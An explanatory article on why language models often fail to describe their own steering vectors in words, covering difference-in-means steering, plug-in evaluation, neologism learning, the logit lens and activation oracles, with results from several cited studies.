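# Why a language model may fail to describe its own steering vector in words

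## What counts as a failed description of a steering vector

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a running language model's internal state to change its behavior. One vector makes a model flatter its user, and another makes it keep returning to oceans. Researchers can ask the model to describe what a vector does, but the descriptions are often poor. Some are empty, some name the wrong behavior, and some read well but don't produce the behavior when given to the model as an instruction.

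### How steering works

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, at each of its many layers, it computes a long list of numbers, the activation. A layer takes in the list from the layer below, adds something to it and passes it on. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and most steering takes place there. If h is the activation at some layer and v is the steering vector, the steered activation is

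h' = h + αv

where α is a number that the experimenter picks. The later layers then process h' as they would any other activation, and the model's weights stay as they were.

On its own, α says little, because vectors and activations differ in length (the square root of the sum of their squared entries). When Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, steered two large open models, they used values of α from 3.5 to 6 for Qwen3-235B and concentrated on values from 7 to 10 for Llama 3.1 405B. Those figures do not reveal which model got the harder push. Relative strength does:

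r = α‖v‖ / ‖h‖

With an activation of length 50, a vector of length 10 and α = 2, r is 2 × 10 / 50 = 0.4. Using r is more practical than fixing α because, according to *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), activation lengths vary so much with depth and between model families that the same α can be negligible at one layer and overwhelming at another.

*Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026) reports a search over eight values of the steering strength r, from 0.05 to 0.5, at 28 layers of a model, using a vector meant to move its prose between calm and storm. Steering worked best in the middle layers at moderate to high r, but coherence fell as r rose. So a model steered strongly enough for the vector to have a clear effect may no longer answer questions well, including questions about the vector.

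The usual recipe for making a vector is subtraction. The experimenter collects responses that show a behavior and responses that do not, runs both sets through the model, records the activations at one layer and computes

v = average activation on the positive responses − average activation on the negative responses

This is the difference-in-means vector. Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, average activations over every token of the responses. Other researchers record activations at only one position, such as the token that gives the answer. If the examples come in pairs, one can also subtract within each pair and average the differences. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains why this gives the same vector.

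The subtraction is meant to cancel whatever the two sets share and leave the behavior, but it keeps every consistent difference between them. For the trait "formality", one example pair in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts a request for a professional email about quarterly performance with a request to text a friend about how the quarter went. The two requests differ in formality, but also in medium, reader and, very likely, the length of the response.

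### Three routes to a description

The most direct way to get a description is to ask the model while it is steered. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) told Claude models that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into their activations, added the vector for some word, and asked whether the model detected a thought and what it was about. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20 percent of trials at the best layer and strength. Naming the right word may not show that the model detected the injection, because a vector for "bread" makes the word "bread" likelier even in a sentence about injected thoughts. Lindsey therefore counted a success only if the model reported the injection before it mentioned the word.

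Another way to get a description is to give the vector to a separate model. An activation oracle is a language model fine-tuned to answer questions about activations inserted into its input (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025, *Activation Oracles*). A natural language autoencoder pairs a model that turns an activation into text with a model that rebuilds the activation from that text.

An experimenter can also train a new word for the effect and ask the model what the word means. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) develops this method. Training changes only the new word's embedding, which is its entry in the model's input vocabulary. To get a word for a steering vector, the experimenter can train it on text that the steered model wrote. The model then answers unsteered, so steering can't make its answer incoherent, but the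 description depends on the training run as well as the vector.

### Plug-in evaluation

Whichever route produced it, a description can sound right without being right. Hewitt and colleagues therefore propose plug-in evaluation: put the description into the prompt of the unsteered model and measure whether the behavior appears. A convenient way to report the result is as a share of the vector's own effect:

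gap closed = (score with description − base score) / (steered score − base score)

Suppose a judge rates responses for flattery from 0 to 100. The unsteered model scores 10, the steered model scores 80, and the unsteered model with the description in its prompt scores 24. The description closes (24 − 10) / (80 − 10) = 14/70, or 20 percent of the gap. At 100 percent, the description would raise the score as much as the vector does. At 0 percent it would have no effect on the score, and a negative percentage would mean it lowered the score.

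Some published percentages use a different denominator. Hewitt and colleagues started from a set of example responses rather than a vector, so they used the score of those examples in place of the steered score in the formula above. Their figures show how far a description moves the score toward that of the examples.

The measure also inherits any faults in the score it uses. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (Park, Ramamurthi and Terry, 2025) used the same formula to compare ways of getting short answers from Mistral 7B Instruct. The fine-tuned version closed −16.5 percent of the gap by mean word count and 86.9 percent by median, because some of its answers repeated themselves until they hit the length limit. If a vector barely changes the score, the ratio means very little because its denominator is close to zero. The measure can't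 detect effects that the score leaves out. If the steered answers were flattering and unusually short, a description could close the whole flattery gap without capturing the shortness.

### Four kinds of failure

Sometimes the model gives no usable description. At low strengths, Claude Opus 4.1 typically reported no injected thought, and at sufficiently high strengths it often produced garbled text. Lindsey also records a case in between, where the model denied detecting anything while the vector for "ocean" was active, but added that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed". Trained words can also produce gibberish. Park and colleagues trained a word for child-friendly answers, asked Mistral 7B Instruct to describe such answers, and got the terms "Mutexpoitary" and "Poornessily". The model then explained "Poornessily" as making things simple and easy to understand, which is roughly correct.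 Park and colleagues guess that both terms were failed attempts to output the trained word itself.

A wrong description is fluent and specific but names the wrong concept. Lederman and Mahowald injected vectors for 821 concepts. At its best layer, Qwen3-235B claimed to detect an injection in 53.9 percent of coherent trials, but its rate of naming the right concept peaked at 13.9 percent, at a different layer. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 3,542 were "apple". Llama 3.1 405B also favored "apple", but in only 21.3 percent of its wrong guesses. Repeating the same guess for different vectors does little to describe any of them, even if a few may carry a trace of apple.

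Vague descriptions are harder to score because they are not exactly false. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* reports that 49.4 percent of an oracle's answers about the reasoning of Qwen3 models were generic. A typical answer said that the model "is uncertain about its calculations", which fits most mathematics problems. The oracle was reading ordinary activations, so the percentage does not apply to steering vectors, but an answer that generic would also fail as a description of a vector. Vagueness has also been hard to fix. De Schamphelaere, Karvonen and colleagues (2026) changed the training of activation oracles in four ways, partly to address vagueness and hallucination, and report substantial gains in ease of use but only marginal gains in capability.

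How precise a description needs to be depends on its use. In Lindsey's example of a successful identification, Claude Opus 4.1 linked a vector made from text in capital letters to loudness or shouting. That is a good clue for a human reader, but a model given it as an instruction might well produce exclamation marks rather than capital letters.

The remaining kind of failure is a plausible description that does not reproduce the behavior. Hewitt and colleagues trained a word in Gemma-3-4B-IT to produce long answers, and when they asked for synonyms, the model offered "detailed", which most people would accept. But when they asked Gemma for a "detailed" answer, it wrote 733 words on average, compared with 778 with no such request and 1,512 in the training examples. The synonym therefore moved the average away from the training length, by 6 percent of the gap. Reading the description would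 not have revealed this, and it could also lead someone to reject a useful description. Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for a word trained to produce single-sentence answers. The synonym seems unrelated, but asking for "a lack answer" cut the average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, about 65 percent of the way to the 1.2 sentences of the training examples.

### The label and the effect

A description can be called wrong only by comparison with some standard. In most experiments, that standard is the label the experimenter gave the vector. In Anthropic's *Persona vectors*, for example, the experimenter names and describes a trait such as "evil", and an automated pipeline returns a vector. The subtraction used to compute the vector doesn't guarantee that the vector produces the named trait, or only that trait.

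A steering vector often fails to produce the behavior it is named after. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested vectors for 36 behaviors in Llama2-7B chat and found that steering made the named behavior less likely on roughly a third of the test samples. For individual behaviors, the share ranged from 3 to 50 percent. A vector's effect on the output also depends on the activation it is added to (*Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation*, 2026). Labels can also be wrong when the direction comes from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many separate features. People usually name such a feature after the texts on which it is most active, and *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) warns that this name may not describe what steering with the feature does.

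The post *We're talking past our models* shows more thoroughly how a steering vector's label can differ from its effect. Its experiment used an "evil" vector for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, built with Anthropic's method. An AI judge scored the steered responses 92.89 out of 100 for evil, so the label seemed accurate. But when a new word was trained on those responses, the model described the word as a sort of masochistic existential dread, with evil in a minor role. Responses that used the word still scored 80.21 for evil. When the model was then prompted to be dreadful but not evil, the activations on the resulting text lay about as far along the "evil" vector as those on steered text, but the evil score dropped to 18.71.

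"Dread" is a wrong description if judged against the vector's label, but at least partly right if judged against the vector's effect. The post argues that the vector is better understood as a dread vector that brings evil with it, but this goes beyond the evidence. Dreadful text lies along the vector, which shows a resemblance, but text from an "evil but not dreadful" prompt lay only slightly less far along it. A word trained on the original evil responses, before any steering, also came out as plain evil. Some of the dread may therefore come from how steering affects this model's prose in general.

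Some vectors have no label. When Lindsey injected random vectors into Claude Opus 4.1, the model reported an injected thought in 9 of 100 trials and named words with no discernible pattern. Lindsey suspects that the model made these up, but this can't be confirmed because the vectors have no known meaning to check against. Plug-in evaluation doesn't need a label because it compares the description with the behavior. A vector's effect is therefore a better standard than its label for studying why descriptions fail, although much of the available evidence comes from scoring descriptions against the label.

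### Five readings of a failure

A description can fail by the standard of effect for several reasons. The target may be ineffable, meaning that no text within a stated length reproduces the behavior to a stated accuracy. Suitable words may exist, but the describer is too weak to derive them from the vector. The activations may be off-distribution, differing in length, direction or both from those in the model's or the describer's training, which leaves the describer little information to work from. The vector may be mixed, with two or more separable effects, and the description covers only one. Or the description may be true but coarse, leaving out details that the behavior depends on.

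Several of these readings can be true at once. For example, a vector might carry both evil and dread, garble the steered model's own answers at the strength used, and be given to an oracle that tends to generalities. Three of the readings would then be true, and fixing only one of the problems could leave the description about as bad as before.

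## A target that no words capture

A description may fail because the target is ineffable, so that no good description exists at the length and accuracy required.

### Length and tolerance

Take a steering vector and a set of test prompts. For any text t, let D(t) be the difference in behavior between the steered model and the unsteered model with t in its prompt. The target is ineffable at length L and tolerance ε if

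D(t) > ε for every text t of at most L tokens

If the score is the percentage of the gap closed, D can be the score's distance from 100 percent. With L = 50 and ε = 20 percentage points, the target is ineffable if no text of 50 tokens or fewer closes between 80 and 120 percent of the gap. A larger L or ε makes it harder for a target to count as ineffable. Whether it does also depends on the model, since a text that works in one model may do nothing in another.

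The tolerance is needed because, almost surely, no prompt gives a model exactly the activations that steering gives it, as Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*. A context window holds only finitely many prompts, so the activations that prompts can produce are scattered points in a continuous space. The squared distance between a steered activation and the activation from any one prompt is a function of the model's weights, and it is zero either for all weights or only on a set of weights with probability zero. They show that it is not zero for some weights, so an exact match has probability zero. They argue that ordinary training does not change this, and they extend the proof to difference-in-means vectors.

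They also ran a search that recovers prompts from activations, using three models of about a billion parameters or fewer. The search recovered the prompts from ordinary activations, but for steered activations, including some from an "evil" vector, it found no match even for the first token. The nearest available tokens mostly spelled out the original prompt, which produced unsteered answers.

If "ineffable" meant that no prompt could match the steered activations exactly, this theorem would make practically every steering vector ineffable. By that standard, a prompt that missed by a billionth would fail. Mishra and colleagues leave for future work how close a prompt can get. They also accept that a prompt can produce behavior similar to steering through different activations. The theorem therefore doesn't settle whether a prompt can reproduce the behavior to within some tolerance.

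### Missing words, missing concepts

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, a position paper by Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), starts from the premise that people and models divide up the world differently, so each has some concepts that the other lacks. It recommends coining new words for both kinds of concept. One of its examples is the Dutch "gezelligheid", which has no single-word English equivalent but can be explained in a short phrase, as a sense of warmth and coziness in company, sometimes with friendship. Despite its title, the paper concedes that existing words may be enough to describe any concept, though the description might be "long and cumbersome". The advantage it then claims for new words is that they are short and combine well, as "house" does in "houseboat".

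Whether a person has a concept is a fact about that person, and it doesn't determine whether some text would produce the matching behavior in a model. Hewitt and colleagues cite work in which researchers extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that plays better than any human, and taught them to four top grandmasters who had lacked them. AlphaZero stayed the same while the grandmasters learned.

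Conversely, a text can be clear to people but have little effect on the model. In one of the position paper's experiments, an early Gemma model was instructed to write between 400 and 600 words, or between 600 and 1,000, and never complied on the test questions. When a trained word replaced "ensure" in the same instruction, many more answers had the right length. In another experiment, Gemma had to guess a number from 1 to 9. It mostly guessed 5 or 7, so even after 100 guesses it had only about a 20 percent chance of having hit the right number, whereas random guessing passes 99 percent after 40. A trained word for "different" made the guesses much more varied.

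No one would call "between 400 and 600 words" ineffable in the everyday sense, yet in this model it could fail plug-in evaluation.

### Arguing from failure to ineffability

Someone who concludes from a failed description that the target is ineffable is making this argument:

1. The describer produced no text that reproduces the behavior.
2. If such a text existed, the describer would have produced it.
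3. So no such text exists.

The argument is valid, and plug-in evaluation can establish premise 1. Its strength therefore depends on premise 2, which is a claim about the describer's ability. If the describer often misses descriptions that exist, its failure to find one is weak evidence that none exists.

One text that reproduces the behavior within a given tolerance is enough to refute ineffability at that tolerance and text length, but failed attempts prove it only if they cover every possible text of that length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about 10^250 texts of 50 tokens, which is too many to test.

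Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) encountered this asymmetry in *What's the Magic Word?*, which studies the outputs that a prompt of at most k tokens can produce. (They call a model "k-ε controllable" on a dataset if at most a share ε of the target outputs are out of reach, so their ε is a share of cases, not a tolerance like the ε above.) They used automated searches that could return any string of tokens, meaningful or not. In Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b, prompts of up to 10 tokens could make the true next token of a Wikipedia passage the model's top choice more than 97 percent of the time. When they picked target tokens evenly from the most to the least likely, the search succeeded for only 46.43 percent of them in Falcon-7b. They call the rest unreachable at one point, but they say elsewhere that a prompt search gives only a lower bound on what a model can reach, so a better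 search might have found more.

Bhargava and colleagues prove that a limited number of added tokens can't produce certain outputs from a single self-attention layer, the part of a model that passes information between tokens. If the layer's output on the fixed part of the input is too far from the desired output, no k added tokens can make up the difference. The distance they can cover grows in proportion to k. The proof concerns an exact output of one layer, so it doesn't establish that a whole model can't be brought within some tolerance of a desired behavior.

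A failure to describe a target can be evidence that no description exists, but its strength depends on how often the describer succeeds when one does. Suppose 10 percent of targets cannot be described in words, and the describer finds an existing description 90 percent of the time. After a failure, the chance that the target is indescribable rises to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1), or about 53 percent. If the describer succeeds only 20 percent of the time, the chance rises to just 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8), or about 12 percent. In Lindsey's experiment, Claude Opus 4.1 identified injected words about 20 percent of the time, even though those targets had names. Asking the same describer again adds less evidence than an independent attempt would, because it is likely to fail for the same reason each time.

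Nobody knows the success rate for most describers. The blog post *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, which summarizes the work on trained words, says it is still unknown when models can describe what they have learned. It suggests that models may be worse at describing a behavior that is less tied to particular words.

### Counting directions

Another argument that a steering vector may be impossible to put into words compares the number of possible directions with the number of short texts. It doesn't depend on how well any person or model can describe the vector.

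Suppose a description has to pick out a direction to within a cosine of 0.9, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle. The directions that close to a given one form a cap on a sphere. In d dimensions, the cap covers a share of the sphere of roughly

(sin θ)^(d − 1), where cos θ = 0.9 and sin θ ≈ 0.436

Each dimension shrinks the share by a factor of 0.436, which adds log₂(1/0.436), or about 1.2 bits, to the description needed to pick out a direction. Mistral 7B's activations have 4,096 dimensions, so covering every direction at that size takes at least about 4,900 bits. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log₂(100,000), or about 16.6 bits, so 50 tokens carry at most about 830 bits. Even if every 50-token text corresponded to a different direction, together they would cover less than one part in 2^4,000 of the sphere.

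Most arbitrary directions therefore have no short, exact description. Approximate descriptions could be shorter. About 300 tokens would carry enough bits to reach a cosine of 0.9 with the target, and 50 tokens would be enough for about 0.5. Both figures assume an ideal code, far more efficient than ordinary English, in which every string of tokens, including gibberish, stands for its own direction.

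But this doesn't show whether words can capture a given steering vector, because researchers don't pick their vectors at random. They usually compute a vector from examples of a behavior, and they often generate those examples with a short instruction. One sentence can then describe how they made the vector, even if no sentence can specify its 4,096 numbers.

The argument also doesn't apply to behavior. Many directions can have the same effect on what a model writes, and a description of that effect doesn't need to identify a particular direction. At low relative strength, a random direction may have no visible effect. In that case an empty prompt reproduces the steered behavior within any sensible tolerance, so the target isn't ineffable by the definition above, even though no short text could specify the direction.

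### Training words and asking what they mean

In their later experiments with trained words in Gemma-3-4B-IT, Hewitt and colleagues measured behavior and used no steering vectors. (The "evil" vector described as dread comes from a separate experiment that applied their method to steered text.) Their results show how well a model can put into words a behavior it has learned from examples.

They chose seven targets: long answers, short answers, single-sentence answers, frequent use of the word "like", flattery, refusals and wrong answers. For each target, they had a strong language model answer 700 questions three times with an added instruction such as "Be as verbose as possible." These answers were the chosen responses, and the model's default answers were the rejected ones. Each training prompt ended with a request containing the new word, such as "~short" in "Give me a ~short answer". Training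 then adjusted the new word's embedding to make the chosen responses more likely.

The loss they minimized has two terms. If m is the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, then Park and colleagues, who used the same method, write it as

loss = −log σ(β(m_new − m_old)) − log σ(β(log p_new(chosen) − log p_old(chosen)))

"Old" refers to the model before training and "new" to the model with the current embedding. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β sets the scale. The first term falls as the new model prefers the chosen response more strongly than the old model did. The second falls as the chosen response becomes more probable, which keeps the model from widening the margin just by making the rejected response less likely. The trained words closed 92 percent of the gap on average with this loss, and 70 percent with a simpler loss that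 only raised the probability of the chosen responses.

Hewitt and colleagues then asked Gemma to list five synonyms for each word, describe what such responses are like, describe the sentiment of the coming answer, and give an instruction that would cause the behavior. They framed each request in three slightly different ways, for a total of twelve questions per word, and wrote the opening words of each reply so that Gemma would go along with the request. A stronger model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, turned the twelve answers into a one-paragraph instruction, so both models contributed to the long descriptions. The researchers then put this instruction in the prompt of ordinary Gemma for plug-in evaluation.

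The table gives the share of the gap that each method closed on 100 test questions.

| Target | Trained word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
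| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The synonym that Gemma gave most often for each word did worse than the best synonym, closing 25 percent of the gap on average. This is expected because a single word can convey much less than a paragraph.

Long descriptions average 83 percent, compared with 92 percent for the trained words, but their results vary widely. With a tolerance of 20 points, only three of the seven descriptions reproduce their target: short answers, single sentences and flattery. With a tolerance of 30 points, refusals and wrong answers also pass. The description for long answers fails at both tolerances, but it did slightly better than the trained word, so it can hardly have failed because text is a poorer medium than a trained embedding.

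The 127 percent for wrong answers is not a real success, because the score was higher only because the description produced a different behavior from the one in the training examples. The training examples contained factual errors. The description told the model to reply with a random word or string of characters, to cut answers short and to misspell things. A judge scored the results 9.3 out of 10 for wrongness, compared with 7.6 for the training examples.

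All seven targets can probably be described in words, because an English instruction produced the examples for each. To see whether such an instruction works as well as a trained word in the same model, we can look at Hewitt and colleagues' data on five further targets from a steering benchmark called AxBench. These include references to islands and geographical locations, and different forms of the word "write". Gemma itself wrote the training examples from an English description of each target. On a scale from 0 to 2, answers written from the description averaged 1.82 across the five targets, and answers written with the trained word averaged 1.79. With neither, no target scored above 0.4.

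Park and colleagues made a similar comparison in Mistral 7B Instruct. For answers of under 50 words, the English instruction closed 94.8 percent of the gap and the trained word closed 95.5 percent. For child-friendly answers, the instruction was clearly better, closing 85.7 percent compared with 69.2 percent for the trained word. A trained word is a useful control because it shows that something in the prompt can produce the behavior, though in these experiments ordinary English could produce it too.

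### Words that work only on models

Hewitt and colleagues call a word a machine-only synonym if it seems unrelated to a behavior but reliably produces it in a model. Their main example is "lack", Gemma's synonym for the word trained to produce single-sentence answers. Gemma generated a nonsensical explanation in which the trained word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", followed by a list of words with similar meanings, including "no", "absence" and "void".

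But "lack" also worked in a larger model that had never been exposed to the trained word. Asking Gemini-2.5-Flash for "a lack answer" cut its median answer from 37 sentences to 4. Gemma's "lack" recipe for tiramisu ended "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." Asking Gemma for "a record answer" left its average almost unchanged at 42.8 sentences, so odd wording alone does not shorten answers.

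According to *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, "lack" describes the trained word better than "single-sentence" does, because a plain request for a single sentence doesn't produce the same terse tone. That may be true, but the post supports it with an example rather than a measurement. Another of Gemma's synonyms, "statement", shortened answers more than "lack" did. Asking for "a statement answer" brought the average down to 7 sentences, compared with 15.8 for "lack", and most people could guess why "statement" works.

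Other machine-only synonyms have smaller effects. Asking for an "unrivaled" answer closed 25 percent of the gap for flattery, and asking for a "tiny" answer closed 24 percent of the gap for wrong answers. The researchers relied on their own impressions when they claimed that such words mean nothing to people, and "unrivaled" isn't so far from flattery. Still, someone who dismissed "lack" could conclude that no word captures the target when the describer had already found one that works.

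### A target that is hard to instruct

In these experiments, the best candidate for a target that no words capture is the one Hewitt and colleagues call "likely". An answer is likely if Gemini gives it an average probability that exceeds a reference answer's by a set margin. People can easily define this target, but Gemma has no access to Gemini's probabilities, so the definition may be useless as an instruction.

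Hewitt and colleagues trained a word for likely answers, together with words for short answers and for answers with many numbers. When the prompt used the trained word to ask for a likely answer, 67 percent of the answers qualified. When the prompt gave five examples instead (few-shot prompting), 28 percent did.

This difference is large, but few-shot prompts give the model examples rather than a description, and Hewitt and colleagues report no plug-in score for any description of "likely". Their figures suggest that an instruction to be brief might do fairly well. When the five examples showed short answers, 52 percent of Gemma's answers were likely, almost twice as many as when the examples showed likely answers. Such an instruction wouldn't capture everything, because the trained word does more than shorten answers. When asked for answers that were both likely and numerical, the model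 met the "likely" condition more often with trained words than with examples, though only 4 percent of its answers were short. A description that included brevity and something else might do better still.

### A target that is easy to say

The target of using "like" often is a harder test for the inference from failure. "Like" made up 0.3 percent of Gemma's words in ordinary answers and 9 percent in the training examples. The trained word closed 103 percent of that gap, the long description 32 percent, and ten examples in the prompt only 13 percent. Someone who didn't know what the trained word was for might have taken these figures as good evidence that no text could capture the target.

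The strong model that wrote the training examples worked from one English sentence: "In your answer, use the word 'like' as much as possible." Hewitt and colleagues do not report how Gemma responds to that sentence, but Gemma could probably follow it, because the AxBench target of using forms of "write" is a very similar request. On that target, Gemma's score rose from 0 to 1.76 out of 2 with the English description and to 1.78 with the trained word.

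Asked on the questionnaire for synonyms of the trained word, Gemma gave "solitary", "lone", "isolated", "single" and "alone". Hewitt and colleagues had initialized the word's embedding with that of "single", so Gemma seems to have described the starting point and missed what training added. Something similar happened with the words that started from "accurate". Gemma's synonyms for the short-answer word, for example, included "exact", "precise" and "accurate" itself.

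Gemma kept using the word "like" while describing itself, but none of its twelve answers mentioned the habit. It described its tone as "like, super enthusiastic and a little bit goofy" and its responses as focusing on individual elements. The final description did list "like" as one of several informal fillers, amid advice to sound solitary and introspective. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini added this point itself because Gemma said "like" so often. If so, even the 32 percent is due more to what Gemini inferred from Gemma's behavior than to Gemma's own description.

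Premise 2 is false for this target because a good description existed and the describer didn't produce it. The behavior consisted of using one particular word, so a loose tie between behavior and words can't explain the failure. If Gemma can miss a target this easy to state, its failure on a subtler target is weak evidence that the words don't exist.

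## A describer that cannot read the vector

A describer can fail to put a steering vector into words even when the vector carries the information and the words exist, much as Gemma-3-4B-IT failed on "like".

The describer may be unable to extract the information, so nothing in its activations reflects what the vector does. It may extract the information but be unable to put it into words, much as a person can recognize a face without recalling the name. Or it may ignore the vector and guess from the wording of the question and its general knowledge.

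If a vector makes a model write in rhyme and the describer reports "an informal tone", the answer alone doesn't reveal which of these is the cause. Researchers can investigate with a probe, a small classifier they train to predict a label from activations. If a probe can tell from the describer's activations that the vector concerns rhyme, the describer has extracted that information but failed to put it into words. If the answer stays the same when researchers swap in another vector, or leave the vector out, the describer is probably guessing.

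### Reading a vector with the logit lens

The simplest describer, the logit lens, needs no training. As its last step, a language model multiplies the final activation by a matrix W, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The logit lens applies that matrix directly to the steering vector:

scores = Wv

The highest-scoring tokens serve as the description. The lens can't form a phrase, and it skips all the layers that would normally process the vector before the model produces a word.

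In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) used the lens on vectors recovered from fine-tuning. They trained Gemma 3 12B to pick the risky option, or the safe one, in invented scenarios, and confined the training to a small add-on at one layer. The add-on contributed nearly the same direction at every token, so its average output could serve as a steering vector. The top ten tokens for the safety vector at layer 22 included "cautious", "cautions", "lowering" and several words for reduction in other languages, along with "clarinet". Risk and safety vectors from many layers between 20 and 29 were readable in this way.

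Vectors for other tasks were not readable through the lens. In one task, Gemma learned distances and directions from Tokyo, which was identified only by a code name. The top tokens for the resulting vector included "teger", "URI" and "engender", and nothing in the list suggested Japan. Yet adding steering vectors for this task at layers 14 to 16 gave Gemma some ability to identify the city. The word "Tokyo" would have described the target, and the model's later layers could make some use of the vector, so the unreadable list is better explained by the limits of the lens than by a target that is hard to describe.

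A steering vector can produce an effect without pointing toward the word for it. In a similar task with unnamed numerical functions, Wang and colleagues trained several vectors for the same function from different random starting points. The vectors had low cosine similarity to one another and to the obvious candidate, the activation for the function's real name minus the activation for its code name.

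### From untrained to trained describers

Patchscopes and SelfIE, both from 2024, use the layers that the logit lens skips. They insert an activation into a copy of the model, at a chosen position in a prompt that asks for an explanation, and let the copy continue the text. Neither method trains the copy for this. According to *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2026), the lack of training often makes them brittle, because a mid-layer activation differs from the token embeddings that the copy normally receives as input.

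Pan and colleagues instead trained the copy to answer questions about activations. They gave a model an instruction, such as to act like a pirate, followed by a question, such as what color the sky is, and recorded its activations. Another language model wrote questions and answers about the behavior, such as "How will the assistant speak?" and "Like a pirate". The describer, which they call a decoder, learned to give those answers from the activations. They often withheld the activations on the instruction itself so that the decoder could not copy the instruction and had to rely on its effects on the activations at later tokens.

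They tested the decoder on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had a hidden instruction to pretend to be a particular person. The decoder beat SelfIE by 76 percentage points on an easy set of personas and by 77.3 on a hard set, in which every persona was a scientist. Both methods read the same model, so SelfIE's failures on these tests came from the describer.

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) tests these methods in the same way. Each describer received the activation from the last token of a short text, and a judge model scored the answers to questions about the text's gist and details. The paper's own method, AVPO, trains a describer to reconstruct the source text, then trains it further on pairs of better and worse reconstructions. A separate model answers the questions from the reconstruction alone. The table gives scores from 0 to 1 for activations from two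 models.

| Describer | Trained to read activations? | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-Small-24B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | No | 0.027 | 0.017 |
| SelfIE | No | 0.120 | 0.044 |
| Activation oracle | Yes | 0.423 | 0.496 |
| LatentQA | Yes | 0.475 | 0.516 |
| AVPO, best version | Yes | 0.624 | 0.638 |

With gaps this large, a bad description from an untrained describer is almost no evidence about the vector. But the test measures how well a method recovers a text, and a steering vector has no source text, so the trained methods might well rank differently on steering vectors.

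### Training an activation oracle

Activation oracles extend LatentQA with more data and more kinds of tasks. To build an oracle, Karvonen and colleagues start from a copy of the model they want to study. The oracle's prompt contains a layer number, a placeholder token for each activation, and a question. They rescale each activation to match the length of the one already at its placeholder, add it there, and train a small set of extra weights until the oracle answers well.

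The training set has about a million examples. About 64,000 are LatentQA questions about system prompts, and 336,000 are yes-or-no questions, such as whether a movie review is positive. In the other 600,000, the oracle has to predict the words just before or after the ones the activations came from. Any text can supply examples for this task, so it is easy to scale up. None of the examples involves a steering vector or a fine-tuned model.

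Karvonen and colleagues then tested whether oracles could report things that appear nowhere in the input. One test used 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B-IT, each fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word without stating it. The oracle read activations from a prompt demanding the word and named it 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best of the other interpretability methods.

That is a clear improvement, but the oracle still failed four times out of five when the target was a single common word. With a success rate that low, a failure is only weak evidence that a target has no description.

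In another test, Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on biographies of 100 fictional people. They gave each model a prompt containing only a person's name and asked the oracle for facts such as the person's favorite food. In open models, accuracy rose from about 5 percent without oracle training to about 14 percent with the full training set. Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35 percent, but it did about as well with less varied training data, so the variety of the data doesn't explain its higher score.

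The low scores on this test may be partly due to the oracle's input. The fine-tuned models answered more than 80 percent of open questions about the people correctly, but they fell to near chance on yes-or-no versions of the same questions. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the activations may not encode the facts robustly. The oracle can't report facts that the activations don't encode, and without a probe it's hard to tell how much they encoded.

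A third test used vectors more like steering vectors. Karvonen and colleagues ran the same prompt through a model before and after fine-tuning on, for example, risky financial advice, and gave the oracle the difference between the activations. An auditing model then used the oracle's descriptions to work out what the fine-tuning had taught. The auditing model averaged 2 out of 5, meaning it identified the general subject but not that the advice was harmful. A method tuned for such differences scored about the same. The oracle still extracted some information from the difference vectors, though it had never seen one in training.

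### Vague answers and invented ones

*Current activation oracles are hard to use*, a post by Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, reports much less encouraging results. The released oracle for Qwen3-32B gave vague answers 49.4 percent of the time, and it often gave specific but wrong answers. When Qwen was working out how many ice cubes remained in a frying pan, the oracle described it as considering "the number of eggs laid by the first and second hens". When Qwen was about to answer an arithmetic problem, the oracle kept predicting 10 or 12, even when the correct answer was 138 or −8369.

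An answer that barely changes with the input looks like a guess, and training may encourage oracles to guess. Karvonen and colleagues note that they did not train their oracle to express uncertainty, so it often answers even when its confidence is low. Zhao and colleagues measured such guessing with one-sentence summaries of patient notes. When asked for the patient's name, three describers trained on questions and answers, including an activation oracle and LatentQA, invented one in 87 to 99 percent of cases. None gave the right name more than 9 percent of the time. AVPO, which was trained to reconstruct text instead, invented a name in 10 percent of cases and gave the right one in only 3 percent. It was no better at extracting names, but it usually left them out.

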